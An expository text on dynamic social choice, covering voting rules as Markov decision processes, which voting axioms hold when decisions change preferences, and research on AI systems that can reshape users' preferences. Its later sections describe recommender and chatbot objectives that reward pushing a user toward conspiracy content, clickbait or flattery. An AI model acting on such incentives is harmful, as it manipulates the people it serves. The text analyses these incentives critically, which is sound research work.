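Boutilier and Procaccia therefore use only votewise distances, which measure the distance between each voter's old and new ranking and add up the results. Both measures in the table have this form. Elkind and colleagues proved that this restriction limits which voting rules can result. Suppose the goal is a shared favourite, the distance treats all options alike, and bringing an option to the top of a ballot is never harder if it starts higher up. The resulting rules are then exactly the scoring rules. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates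 the option with the fewest first places, is not a scoring rule, and they showed that no votewise distance that treats options alike can produce it from this goal.

### From distances to transition probabilities

Boutilier and Procaccia proved that for any such votewise distance, and a large enough discount factor, there is a social choice MDP whose optimal policies are exactly the voting rules that the distance rationalizes. A distance can rationalize several rules because ties can be broken in different ways.

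The reward each month is the number of voters who rank the winner first, as in the two-state club. The transitions are also simple. When x wins, voters who already rank x first keep their rankings. Every other voter either keeps their ranking or moves straight to the nearest ranking with x on top. If that ranking is at distance d, the voter moves with probability

p = (1/γ)(1/d − (1 − γ))

This formula makes the expected lost reward from each voter equal to that voter's distance. Suppose the group keeps choosing x. A voter who does not rank x first costs the group 1 this month, and with probability 1 − p the same voter is still unpersuaded next month. The expected discounted loss, L, therefore satisfies

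L = 1 + γ(1 − p)L

Substituting the formula for p gives γ(1 − p) = 1 − 1/d, and so L = d.

For the Borda count with three options and γ = 0.9, the numbers are as follows.

| Winner's place in the voter's ranking | Distance | Chance of moving each month | Expected lost reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | Already agrees | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 0.444 | 2 |

A voter at distance 1 always moves after the first month and produces a loss of exactly 1. A voter at distance 2 moves with probability (1/0.9)(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.444 each month. That voter disagrees for 2.25 months on average, but the average loss is exactly 2 because later months are discounted.

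Under plurality, every voter who disagrees is at distance 1, so they all adopt the winner as their favourite by the next month. If people were this easy to persuade, the choice would affect only the first month's reward, and the planner would do best to pick the option that the most voters rank first.

The formula doesn't always produce a valid probability. A voter who never moves adds a penalty of 1 a month forever, or 1/(1 − γ) in total after discounting, and no voter can add more than that. Boutilier and Procaccia therefore assume that γ is greater than 1 − 1/D, where D is the largest distance between any two rankings. They call this assumption mild, and it doesn't become stricter with more voters, though it does with more options if the distance counts swaps. At γ = 0.9, for example, a voter's total penalty can be at most 10, but an option ranked last of twelve is 11 swaps from the top,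 so the formula gives a negative probability.

### Why the nearest option is worth the most

If all n voters ranked x first from the start, choosing x forever would be worth n/(1 − γ). Each voter who starts at distance d reduces this by d in expectation. The value of choosing x forever is therefore

n/(1 − γ) − (total distance to x)

For the club, n/(1 − γ) = 50, so a is worth 50 − 4 = 46, b is worth 50 − 3 = 47 and c is worth 50 − 8 = 42. Direct calculation also gives 47 for b, since it earns 2 in the first month, the other three members then switch to b, and the remaining months are worth 0.9 × 50 = 45.

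This compares only policies that never change their choice, but a planner could not do better by switching. When a voter moves to a ranking with b on top, the distance to b falls by the full d, and by the triangle inequality the distance to any other option falls by at most d. If b was the nearest option before the move, it is still at least tied for nearest afterwards, so the planner has no reason to switch. Trying a for one month and then choosing optimally is worth about 46.3, less than the 47 from choosing b throughout.

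Boutilier and Procaccia point out that a single choice would therefore be enough. The group picks an option once, keeps it, and lets preferences adjust. Repeated votes would only confirm the first result, so this is a very special case of dynamic social choice.

The proof also depends on calculating each voter's loss separately. This works for a shared favourite, because each ballot can be checked on its own. But whether a candidate is a Condorcet winner depends on all the ballots together, so the theorem doesn't cover Dodgson's rule. Boutilier and Procaccia call extending the theorem in this way highly nontrivial.

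### Voters built to fit the rule

The theorem is not evidence that people change their minds in this way. The clearest sign is that the formula for the voters' behaviour depends on γ, the planner's patience, whereas real voters would not become easier to persuade just because the planner cared more about next year.

Suppose the members keep the probabilities of 1 and 0.444 but the planner's discount factor γ falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A voter who ranks the winner third now adds 1/(1 − 0.6 × 0.556) = 1.5 to the total loss instead of 2. Options a and b then tie with a total loss of 3 each, and for any lower discount factor a is strictly better. The Borda count still elects b, but it is no longer the optimal policy. As γ approaches zero, every voter who disagrees adds about 1 to the total loss, and the best rule approaches plurality.

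Even with γ fixed, different dynamics can make the same rule optimal. In their Borda example, Boutilier and Procaccia use a different distance, which adds up how many points each option gains or loses between two rankings. The distances are then 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 2, and at γ = 0.9 the chances of moving are 0.444 and 0.167. These voters are much harder to persuade, but the Borda count is still optimal. Different goals can also lead to the same rule. Elkind and colleagues show that counting changed ballots still gives plurality when the goal is only for more than half the voters to share a favourite.

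The Borda count can also be explained without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one outing is the best and the members' rankings are noisy guesses. Each member independently ranks the best outing first, second or third with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The probability of the club's ballots is then proportional to 4³ × 1² = 64 if a is best, 2³ × 4² = 128 if b is best, and 1³ × 2² = 4 if c is best. These numbers are 2 raised to the power of each option's Borda score, so the Borda winner is always the most likely to be best. The handbook by Brandt and colleagues gives the general version, which works for every scoring rule. A club that uses the Borda count could be steering its members towards agreement, trying to find out which outing is best, or doing neither.

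Boutilier and Procaccia present their result as a proof of concept, acknowledging that it holds only for very specific social choice MDPs. They note that designers of artificial agents could build in the required transitions. For people, the theorem gives a condition to check: a scoring rule is optimal if each voter's expected loss matches the points the rule takes away for a lower ranking. Checking this condition would require the same data on preference change that the construction did not need.

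The reward function also needs a defence. Boutilier and Procaccia consider it a natural measure of social benefit and mention juries, which in many jurisdictions must reach a unanimous verdict. But a jury is also supposed to reach the correct verdict, and this reward would be just as high if all twelve jurors agreed on the wrong one. In the club, choosing b forever is worth 47, with 20 coming from the two original supporters and 27 from the three converts. If members were counted by their original favourites, a would be worth 30 and b 20, so the case for b depends on counting converts in full, as it did in the two-state club.

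Boutilier and Procaccia suggest giving different types of voters different distances, which would produce new voting rules that give more influence to people who are hard to persuade. Suppose voters 4 and 5 adopt any winner after one month, even one they rank last, while voters 1, 2 and 3 behave as before. The total loss from choosing a falls from 4 to 2, and a becomes optimal. Now let voters 1 and 2 exchange ballots with voters 4 and 5. The club still has three ballots for abc and two for bca, but the total loss is 4 for a and 3 for b, so b becomes optimal. The best rule is therefore anonymous only among voters of the same type.

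## Which voting axioms survive when decisions change preferences

A policy based partly on who cast which ballot may or may not count as unfair, depending on whether the planner applies the anonymity axiom to the policy or to the reward function. Other axioms raise the same issue. Parkes and Procaccia apply axioms to the policy, while Kulkarni and Neth apply them to the reward function and accept whichever policy then yields the most reward.

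### Axioms on the reward function

In Kulkarni and Neth's model, a profile lists utilities instead of rankings. A utility is a number for how much a member values an option. At any profile U, the reward function R gives every option a number, so it also ranks the options: x ranks at least as high as y if R(U, x) ≥ R(U, y). Kulkarni and Neth impose four axioms on this ranking:

- Pareto: if every member values x more than y, x ranks higher.
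- Independence: the ranking of x and y depends only on the members' utilities for x and y.
- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if members swap utilities.
- Invariance: the ranking stays the same if each member's utilities shift by a constant, which may differ between members, or if everyone's utilities grow by the same factor.

Invariance lets the planner compare the size of one member's gain with another's loss, but not which of them is better off overall.

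Kulkarni and Neth adapt a 1977 theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers to show that a reward function satisfies all four axioms exactly when it ranks the options in each profile by total utility. For example, if three members would each get 1 more unit of utility from a than from b, and two would each get 2 fewer, then b ranks higher. They call such a reward function quasi-utilitarian. It has the form R(U, x) = f(total utility of x in U), where f is an increasing function that is the same for all profiles. They conclude that the optimal policies are those that maximize the expected discounted sum of f(total utility).

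### When everyone prefers the option that loses

Suppose every member values x at 1 and y at 0. Choosing x doesn't change these values. Once the group has chosen y, everyone values y at 3 from the next month on and still values x at 1. With γ = 0.9, always choosing x is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 per member. Always choosing y yields 0 in the first month and 3 in every later month, which is worth 0.9 × 3 / 0.1 = 27. Choosing x in the first month and y in every later month is worth 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3.

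The best long-run policy therefore picks y at a profile where everyone prefers x. The reward function satisfies Pareto, because it gives x the higher reward at that profile, but the policy does not. A planner who had to satisfy Pareto in every round would choose x each month, and the members would never discover that they could like y. In this example, following the axiom reduces the members' total whenever γ is above 1/3.

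Parkes and Procaccia find it self-evident that a policy should satisfy the axiom. They write that MoveOn's members would be outraged if they all preferred one cause and the organization backed another. Kulkarni and Neth reply that the axiom may be compelling for a sequence of separate votes, but not when the aim is long-run welfare.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the members' preferences cover. If the numbers measure only enjoyment of this month's outing, the members are unanimous only about this month, and a member who foresaw the change and cared about later enjoyment could also want y. If the numbers include everything the members care about, a planner who picks y is overruling all of them to satisfy tastes nobody has yet. MoveOn seems closer to the second case. A member who ranks the environment above tax reform is judging which cause matters more, and the prospect of being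 persuaded otherwise doesn't compensate for losing.

The axiom also has a practical advantage, because anyone can check it against the ballots. The case for y depends on the planner's forecast. If y never changed anybody's tastes, a planner who kept choosing y would deliver 0 instead of 10.

The loss is much smaller under a weaker Pareto axiom. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which applies social choice to training AI models on the preferences of a varied population, uses rules that choose by lottery. Its Pareto axiom requires only that an option everyone prefers get at least as much probability as the other. In the example, the planner could choose x and y with equal probability until y comes up, and then always choose y. Each member's value V satisfies V = 0.5 × (1 + 0.9V) + 0.5 × 27, so V is about 25.5. The strict axiom lowers each member's value by 17, and the lottery version by about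 1.5.

### Adding up rewards from different profiles

Kulkarni and Neth's axioms constrain how the reward function ranks options within a single profile. A planner who weighs this month against the next must also compare rewards from different profiles, and the axioms do not determine how to make that comparison.

The best policy in the example changes if the reward at the later profile is 2 lower per member, whichever option the planner picks there. At that profile y now earns 1 and x earns −1, so y still ranks higher and all four axioms still hold. But always choosing y from the start is now worth 0.9 × 1 / 0.1 = 9, which is less than the 10 from always choosing x.

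The altered reward function is not quasi-utilitarian. The total utility of x is the same in both profiles, but the reward for x is 1 per member in one and −1 in the other, so no single f fits both. The axioms allow a different f for each profile. The proof in Kulkarni and Neth's appendix shows only that the ranking within each profile follows total utility, while their proof about optimal policies relies on a single f. The characterization of optimal policies therefore does not follow from the axioms.

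This gap allows some terrible policies. Suppose choosing y would make everyone value both options at 0 forever. Any single increasing f then favours always choosing x. But suppose the reward for both options also includes a bonus of 2 per member once everyone values them at 0. Choosing y then yields 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18, against 10 for x, so the planner's best policy is to destroy the members' enjoyment of everything. All four axioms still hold. The bonus could also depend on one member's tastes, so that the planner steers the whole group towards profiles that suit voter 1. The anonymity axiom would not prevent this, because it covers only the ranking within each profile.

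An extra axiom could require that a higher total utility earn a higher reward and that equal totals earn equal rewards, even in different profiles. This would guarantee a single f but not determine its shape. Suppose f turns utilities of 0, 1 and 3 per member into rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1 per member. Always choosing y is then worth 0.9 × 1.1 / 0.1 = 9.9 per member to the planner, and always choosing x is worth 10, so the planner sticks with x, even though each member's own discounted utility would be 27 under y and 10 under x. If f is a straight line, as in ordinary utilitarianism, this cannot happen, because the planner's total rises and falls with the sum of the members' own totals.

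The extra axiom is also hard to reconcile with the reason for invariance. If shifting everyone's utilities by a constant makes no real difference, then valuing y at 3 and x at 1 is the same as valuing y at 1 and x at −1. Within a single profile the shift is harmless, since the gap between y and x is 2 either way. Over time, the shift accounts for the whole difference between 27 and 9. To add up utilities over several months, the planner needs a common zero and a common unit for all the profiles the group might pass through.

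The planner needs to compare utilities across profiles only when decisions affect which profiles occur. If preference change is exogenous, every policy passes through the same profiles with the same probabilities. Adding a constant to utility at one profile then changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Utility profiles don't contain the information for that comparison, because they don't distinguish a real change in well-being from a change in the measuring scale (Morreau and Weymark 2016, *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*). In the paper's example, one option gives two people utilities of 40 and 70, and another gives both 50. Everyone's well-being then halves, so the numbers become 20 and 35 for the first option and 25 each for the second. If the unit of measurement also halves, the original numbers return. A planner might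 maximize the total while people are doing well but favour the worse off once anyone falls below a threshold. That planner should switch to the second option, but the independence axiom forbids it because the numbers are the same as before.

Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to record the scale along with the utilities. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they stand for. Nebel also suggests that theorists should compare several profiles because people's interests could have been different or because we may not know what they are. A social choice MDP adds a more concrete reason, since the group actually moves from one profile to another. The planner's choice depends on whether a member who rates y at 3 in June enjoys it three times as much as they enjoyed x in March or has just started using bigger numbers.

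Rankings avoid the problem of scale but leave out how strongly people feel. If the reward is the share of members who rank the winner first, always choosing x is worth 10 and always choosing y is worth 9, because a first choice valued at 3 counts the same as one valued at 1. This reward is easy to compare across months, but maximizing it leads to the opposite policy.

### A dictator under an anonymous reward

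Even an anonymous reward function can produce a policy that treats members very unequally. Suppose two members choose between a and b, and the reward is the number who rank the winner first. One member always comes to favour the winner by the next month, while the other never changes their mind.

If the follower favours a and the immovable voter favours b, always choosing b earns 1 in the first month and 2 in every later month, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Always choosing a earns 1 every month, which is worth 10. If their favourites are swapped, a is worth 19 and b 10. When they agree, their shared favourite is worth 20. The optimal policy therefore picks the immovable voter's favourite at every profile, which makes that voter a dictator. The reward counts the two members equally, but their transition models differ. Choosing the immovable voter's favourite earns more because the follower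 will come to favour it too.

One immovable voter can outweigh nine followers. If all nine initially favour a, always choosing a is worth 90, while always choosing b is worth 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91. With ten followers, the two options tie.

When the planner works with counts, a dictator must be the only member of their type. Two immovable voters are therefore enough to rule out dictatorship, but the followers may still have no influence. Suppose three immovable voters and two followers choose between a and b. One extra immovable supporter is worth 10 to an option, because that person is satisfied every month, while a follower's initial preference affects only the first month's reward. The option with more immovable supporters always wins, so the two followers never influence the result.

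The planner can restore equal treatment by requiring the policy itself to be anonymous. In the two-member example, the same option, say a, must then win at both profiles where the members disagree. The value stays at 19 if the immovable voter favours a, but falls to 10 if that voter favours b. This loss seems worth accepting if the members are supposed to have an equal say, because being hard to persuade doesn't by itself entitle anyone to more influence.

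### Condorcet consistency

Requiring Condorcet consistency every month can reduce later rewards, as requiring Pareto optimality can. It also conflicts with Kulkarni and Neth's ranking within a single month. In the example where three members gain 1 from a and two lose 2, the majority prefers a, but b has the higher total utility. The monthly axiom makes most sense when each decision has to be acceptable on its own to the people it affects at the time.

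If the axiom were applied to whole policies, members could take later consequences into account, but there may be no Condorcet winner among the policies. *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2016) gives the example of a legislature with three equal groups, A, B and C, deciding on a moderate reform. If the reform passes, the legislature may find that a more radical version is feasible, and would then vote on that too. The payoffs are as follows.

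| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate reform | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Radical reform | −2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the radical version has a 50% chance of being feasible, and B and C would vote for it if it were. Passing the moderate reform then has an expected payoff of −0.5 for A, 2.5 for B and −0.5 for C, so A and C vote against it. A and B would both gain from a binding promise to stop at the moderate reform. But majority preferences over the three policies form a cycle, because A and B prefer the moderate reform with that promise to no reform, B and C prefer leaving the radical option open to making the promise, and A and C prefer no reform to leaving it open.

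Roessler and colleagues prove a result for a finite series of two-way majority votes in which voters look ahead and are never indifferent. If a majority prefers some other policy to the one produced by voting step by step, both policies belong to a Condorcet cycle, and applying the axiom to whole policies fails to pick a winner. If a policy beats all others, step-by-step voting already produces the same outcomes as applying the axiom to whole policies.

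The voters in this theorem judge every policy by a fixed set of final payoffs. If their tastes change, the axiom also needs a rule for whether to use their earlier or later tastes. In *A Solution Concept for Majority Rule in Dynamic Settings* (2009), Bernheim and Slavov define a "Dynamic Condorcet Winner", which corresponds to an equilibrium in a large class of majority-rule games. They prove that one exists when people are patient enough. Because this result uses a different definition of a winner, it doesn't guarantee that any policy beats every other policy in a majority vote.

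### Monotonicity

When one option prepares people for another, a planner may have good reason to drop an option that voters have just moved up their rankings, which violates monotonicity.

Consider a club of two that can see a film, take a walk or go on a mountain hike. The reward is again the number of members who rank the winner first. The first member always ranks the hike first. The second starts with the ranking film, walk, hike. After a walk, the second member moves the walk to the top. A hike doesn't change the second member's ranking if their favourite is the film, but if their favourite is the walk, they will permanently prefer the hike after trying it.

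| Second member's favourite | Film now | Walk now | Hike now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film | 16.4 | 17.1 | 16.4 |
| Walk | 17.1 | 18.1 | 19 |

The table gives the value of each choice at γ = 0.9, assuming the planner chooses optimally afterwards. The planner chooses the walk when the second member's favourite is the film, but chooses the hike when that member's ranking is walk, film, hike. Nothing else in the profile has changed, so the walk loses because one member ranks it higher.

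The group passes through both profiles in consecutive months, so the violation isn't only hypothetical. It is reasonable if the planner uses the ballots to judge how far each person has come towards liking the hike. If the ballots are meant as votes for this month's outing, the violation seems perverse, because the member's extra support for the walk makes it lose.

### Independence

Arrow's independence axiom concerns a group ranking, so it does not apply directly to a policy that selects only a winner. Kulkarni and Neth can impose it on their reward function because that function ranks the options. But how two options rank by long-run value can depend on a third, even when the reward function satisfies independence.

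Suppose everyone values x at 1, y at 0, and a third option, z, at 0.75. Choosing y would permanently raise everyone's value for z to 3. Always choosing x is worth 10 per member, while choosing y once and z from then on is worth 27. Now suppose everyone values z at 0.1, and choosing y has no effect on people with so little interest in z. The best policy is then to choose x every month. The members' utilities for x and y are the same in both cases, but the planner starts with y in the first and x in the second. Option z affects the choice between x and y because the planner would choose z after y. Independence is therefore still a reasonable axiom for one month's reward, but not for the value of everything that follows.

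Arrow's approach also leads to an impossibility when applied to sequences of outcomes. In *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2010) study infinitely many successive generations, each with its own preferences over sequences. An older axiom, stationarity, requires that removing a shared first outcome from two sequences not change how society ranks them. Bossert and Suzumura prove that no rule satisfies both stationarity and Pareto if generations can care about later periods as well as their own, even if society's ranking can contain gaps and cycles.

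The proof uses two sequences, S = a, b, a, b, … and T = b, a, b, a, …. Odd-numbered generations prefer b in their own period and even-numbered ones prefer a, so everyone prefers T to S. Putting an a in front of each sequence gives aS and aT, in which every original outcome comes one period later, so every generation from the second on prefers aS to aT. The first generation gets a either way, but if it breaks the tie by preferring b in period 3, it also prefers aS. Pareto therefore ranks T above S and aS above aT, but stationarity requires S and T to be ranked in the same order as aS and aT.

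Bossert and Suzumura object that, under stationarity, the first generation's preferences still count after that generation's outcome has been removed. They propose removing both together. If each generation cares only about its own period, the rules that satisfy this revised axiom and some standard ones, including Arrow's, are chronological dictatorships. The first generation decides, the second matters only when the first is indifferent, and so on. The model covers only exogenous change, because its preferences don't depend on what society chooses. It also has no comparisons of utility between generations. Kulkarni and Neth avoid the dictatorship by allowing comparisons between people, but they then also need comparisons across profiles.

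### Strategyproofness

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which every nondictatorial single-round voting system with three or more alternatives can be manipulated. The theorem assumes that every alternative can win. Since no reasonable voting rule is strategyproof even in one round, Parkes and Procaccia treat strategyproofness as moot in their model.

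Policies that plan ahead still create new reasons to lie. In the outings example, a member who truthfully reports the ranking walk, film, hike gets the hike, their last choice. By reporting film, walk, hike, they get the walk, their first choice. In the example with the immovable voter, the follower can turn a certain defeat into a tie by convincing the planner that they will never change their mind either. That example has only two options, and nobody has a reason to lie in a single majority vote between two options.

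It is harder to judge whether a lie benefits a voter over several months. If a false ballot changes the winner and the winner changes the voter's tastes, the voter might be better off by the tastes they had in March but not by those they have in June. A long-run definition of strategyproofness has to specify which tastes count.

Parkes and Procaccia also discuss a mechanism by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein that links many decisions and requires each person's reports across them to match the expected distribution of preferences. Truthful reporting becomes nearly optimal as the number of decisions grows. But this result requires preferences to be independent across decisions, and they aren't when each choice changes what people want. Truthful voting remains a sensible aim, though people have more reason to misreport their preferences if a planner uses those reports to predict how they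 will change.

### Nondictatorship on profiles that never occur

Suppose the follower starts by favouring a and the immovable voter favours b. The optimal policy always picks the immovable voter's favourite. To satisfy nondictatorship, the planner only has to pick b at the profile where the immovable voter favours a and the follower favours b. The group never reaches this profile, because the immovable voter never favours a. The policy is now formally nondictatorial, but b still wins every month and the value is still 19.

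An obvious remedy is to require that no voter's favourite win at every profile the group reaches. With a deterministic policy that depends only on the current profile, there are three possibilities in this example:

- If a wins at the start, nothing changes, and the follower's favourite wins every month.
- If b wins at the start and again once both members favour it, the immovable voter's favourite wins every month.
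- If b wins at the start and a wins once both members favour b, the follower goes back to favouring a and the cycle repeats.

Only the last policy passes the stricter test, which is meant to protect the members. To pass it, the planner must choose a every second month even though both members want b. This policy is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.3, compared with 19.

The stricter test fails because it doesn't distinguish a voter who controls the result from one who happens to agree with it. To tell them apart, the planner has to ask what would win if the voter wanted something else, which can mean looking at profiles that never occur. The original axiom covers those profiles, but a single exception is enough to satisfy it. A better test would measure how often changing one voter's ballot would change the winner.

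| Axiom | Does it still have a clear meaning? | Can a policy still satisfy it? | Is there still a good case for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto, applied to the reward | Yes | It doesn't constrain the policy directly | Yes, but it doesn't settle how to compare months |
| Pareto, applied to each decision | Yes | Yes, sometimes at a high cost | Mainly if preferences already take the future into account |
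| Anonymity of the policy | Yes | Yes, sometimes at a cost | Yes, where members should have an equal say |
| Condorcet consistency in each round | Yes | Yes, sometimes at a cost | Yes, where each decision must be acceptable on its own |
| Condorcet consistency over whole policies | Only after fixing whose tastes count | There may be no winner to choose | Weak, since it often gives no answer |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes, but the optimal policy may not | Yes, if ballots are votes for this month's outcome |
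| Independence | Yes, for a ranking of options | The reward can, but long-run values may not | Only within a single month |
| Strategyproofness | For one round; over time, only after fixing whose tastes count | With three or more possible winners, only a dictatorship can in one round | Yes, as an aim |
| Nondictatorship | Yes | Yes, sometimes without changing any actual decision | Yes, but it needs a better measure of influence |

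## Whose preferences count when a decision changes them

When preferences change over time, some voting axioms have no clear meaning until someone decides whether to apply them to voters' earlier or later preferences. Every reward function in a social choice MDP involves the same decision. The choice matters when a decision itself changes voters' preferences, because they can approve of the result afterward even if it goes against what they wanted when the decision was made.

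Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a decision doesn't settle whose preferences count. One test of a nudge's legitimacy is whether the person later approves of it (a nudge is a small change in how options are presented). Pettigrew, a philosopher, discusses an objection by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that if the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values, they may approve only because of that change.

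### When the evaluator is part of what changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapted the Markov decision process (MDP) to decisions that can change preferences. Their dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) has an ordinary state, s, and what they call the person's cognitive state, θ. The cognitive state includes everything that affects the person's evaluations at the time, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. An action a can change both states, leading from (s, θ) to (s′, θ′) with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

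Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, which scores all possible steps, including those taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. A person can therefore have a view now about what should happen to them after they change their mind. A policy is optimal by θ if it has the highest expected total reward when θ's reward function scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal by every reachable θ.

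In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing the content puts him in the "influenced" state for the next round, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state.

| Bob's cognitive state | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing the content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the system always to show it to him. No policy is best by both evaluations, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

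Making θ part of the state doesn't remove the ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring whole histories turns a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP if the state also records the history. Because this holds for every scoring rule, it gives no reason to prefer one. The designer of a social choice MDP has already chosen one by writing down a single reward function for all profiles.

The states, transitions and rewards also don't determine whose evaluation should count. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores the nudge at −100 and energized Diana scores it at 100. The problem is mathematically identical to Bob's, but many people would side with natural Bob and energized Diana, and no formula that uses only the states, transitions and rewards can give both answers. One difference is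 that influenced Bob's evaluation may rest on false beliefs. A modeller could use the evaluation Bob would make with correct beliefs, but would then have to say which beliefs are correct.

### Eight ways to choose the evaluator

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, h is the number of rounds, r(θ, t) is the score that cognitive state θ gives to round t, and all sums are expected values. The last column applies when Bob starts in his natural state and there are at least three rounds.

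| Objective | What the planner maximizes | Result for Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), where θₜ is the state at round t | Always show |
| Final reward | Σ r(θₕ, t), where θₕ is the last state | Always show |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t), where θ₀ is the first state | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × r(θ, t), summed over t and θ | Do nothing |
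| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would be under inaction | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current round only | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t), where θ* is one chosen state | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: a Pareto efficient policy among those that every reachable θ scores at least as high as inaction | Do nothing |

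Real-time reward scores each round by the preferences the person has in that round. Over three rounds, always showing the content earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and doing nothing earns 30. Over two rounds, showing the content earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so influence gives the higher total only from the third round on. Recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time optimize something close to this objective. The two-state club example also used it.

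Even if natural Bob scored the content at −1,000, influencing him would still yield more total real-time reward from 13 rounds on. This weakens the defence of real-time reward that Bob would have given a lower score if he really minded. Influenced Bob could also raise his own score in response to a lower one. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting between selves and point out that the two would keep changing their scores to outweigh each other.

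Final reward relies on hindsight, which often improves people's judgement. The researchers think it resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare finished answers, and suggest that this may explain why chatbots flatter their users. Under this objective, influencing Bob is worthwhile even in a single round, because he scores the content at 100 once he has seen it and would otherwise score doing nothing at 10.

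In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but he would be unhappy as one and would come to dislike it. Under final reward, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last round and then have him stop, so that he has his ambition back when he judges the whole period.

Initial reward seems safer, because the system no longer gains directly from changing the preferences used to judge outcomes. But it pushes Derek into a life that he will score at −10 a round. It can also cause lock-in. If Bob is already influenced at the start, the system keeps showing him the content, and if he recovers, it influences him again.

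Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a player comes to enjoy whatever task they do. If the player starts out caring only about delivering plates, a robot that maximizes the player's initial reward function has a reason to stop them from ever delivering an onion, even when delivering one would raise the score.

The next two objectives use a no-influence baseline, which is the probability distribution over the person's future cognitive states if the system never acts. A policy influences the person if it changes this distribution, and an objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition includes unintended side effects.

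Natural shifts reward uses the evaluations the person would have developed without the system. This lets the person mature, but Derek would have kept his ambition, so the system still pushes him into poetry. Constrained real-time reward forbids any influence. It protects both Bob and Derek, but rules out effective therapy.

Both depend on what counts as inaction. In an example about news and clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction but concede this is somewhat arbitrary.

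Privileged reward is harmless if θ* is the right choice, but the formalism doesn't help find the right θ*. One candidate is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, a state they may never reach. Optimizing for θ* can also move the person away from θ*, as it does if Derek's ambition is the privileged evaluation.

ParetoUD is the paper's own attempt to allow good influence without deciding whose evaluation is right. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability": a policy must score at least as high as inaction under every reachable evaluation. A lesson passes if the untaught self scores it 5, the taught self scores it 20, and both score doing nothing 0. Showing Bob the content fails because natural Bob objects, and nudging Diana fails because tired Diana objects.

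*Constructive Alignment* criticizes ParetoUD, arguing that inaction always passes the test and so the criterion would often recommend doing nothing. This is a fair prediction when the selves disagree, but it is not true in general. Pareto efficiency excludes inaction whenever another policy is better by one evaluation and no worse by any other, as in the lesson example.

### Looking further ahead, or less far

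Since the benefits of influence come later, one proposed remedy is to make the system short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues show why no general rule about the planning horizon works. A longer horizon allows kinds of influence that take many rounds, and it gives the benefits time to outweigh the initial losses. But it also includes harms that a shorter horizon leaves out. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

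One proven result for real-time reward covers simple cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and permanent influence. If some policy earns a higher average reward per round after influencing the person than any policy can earn without influencing them, then every optimal policy influences the person when the horizon is long enough.

A shorter horizon can fail too. Suppose a system can show another user a sensational story that is available only today. The story scores 3 but destroys the user's trust, so later rounds score 0. Ordinary news scores 1 every round. The story therefore wins 3 to 1 over one round and 3 to 2 over two. With a horizon of three or more rounds, however, the system maximizes its score by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If it serves both users, no single horizon avoids both kinds of influence.

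Some influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. Suppose an attempt to persuade someone can't be stopped once it begins. It scores −10 in each of the first two rounds and 9 in the third, falling by one point each round after that. Leaving the person alone scores 1 each round. Persuasion is then optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 rounds. A designer could choose a horizon that avoids this, but only by knowing in advance how the influence works.

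Retraining the system on new evaluations may not end lock-in, because Bob's new evaluation depends on what the system has been doing. If he starts out influenced, the system keeps showing him the content, and at the next retraining he still scores it at 100.

Suppose Bob also has a 1% chance each round of recovering on his own. The system then shows him the content again and almost always influences him again, so at a randomly timed retraining he is in his natural state only about 1% of the time. With yearly retraining, it would take about a century on average for one to happen while he is in that state. A pause before each retraining would help if the influence is temporary, because Bob returns to his natural state when the system does nothing, but it would not help if the influence were permanent.

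### A person as a group of selves

Philosophers have considered the same problem in decisions that people make for themselves. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are that person's past, present and future selves. The present self decides on the group's behalf by maximizing the expected value of a weighted average:

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

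Here s is a possible course of events, Uᵢ is the person's utility function at time i if s happens, and the weights add up to 1. The expectation uses the present self's beliefs.

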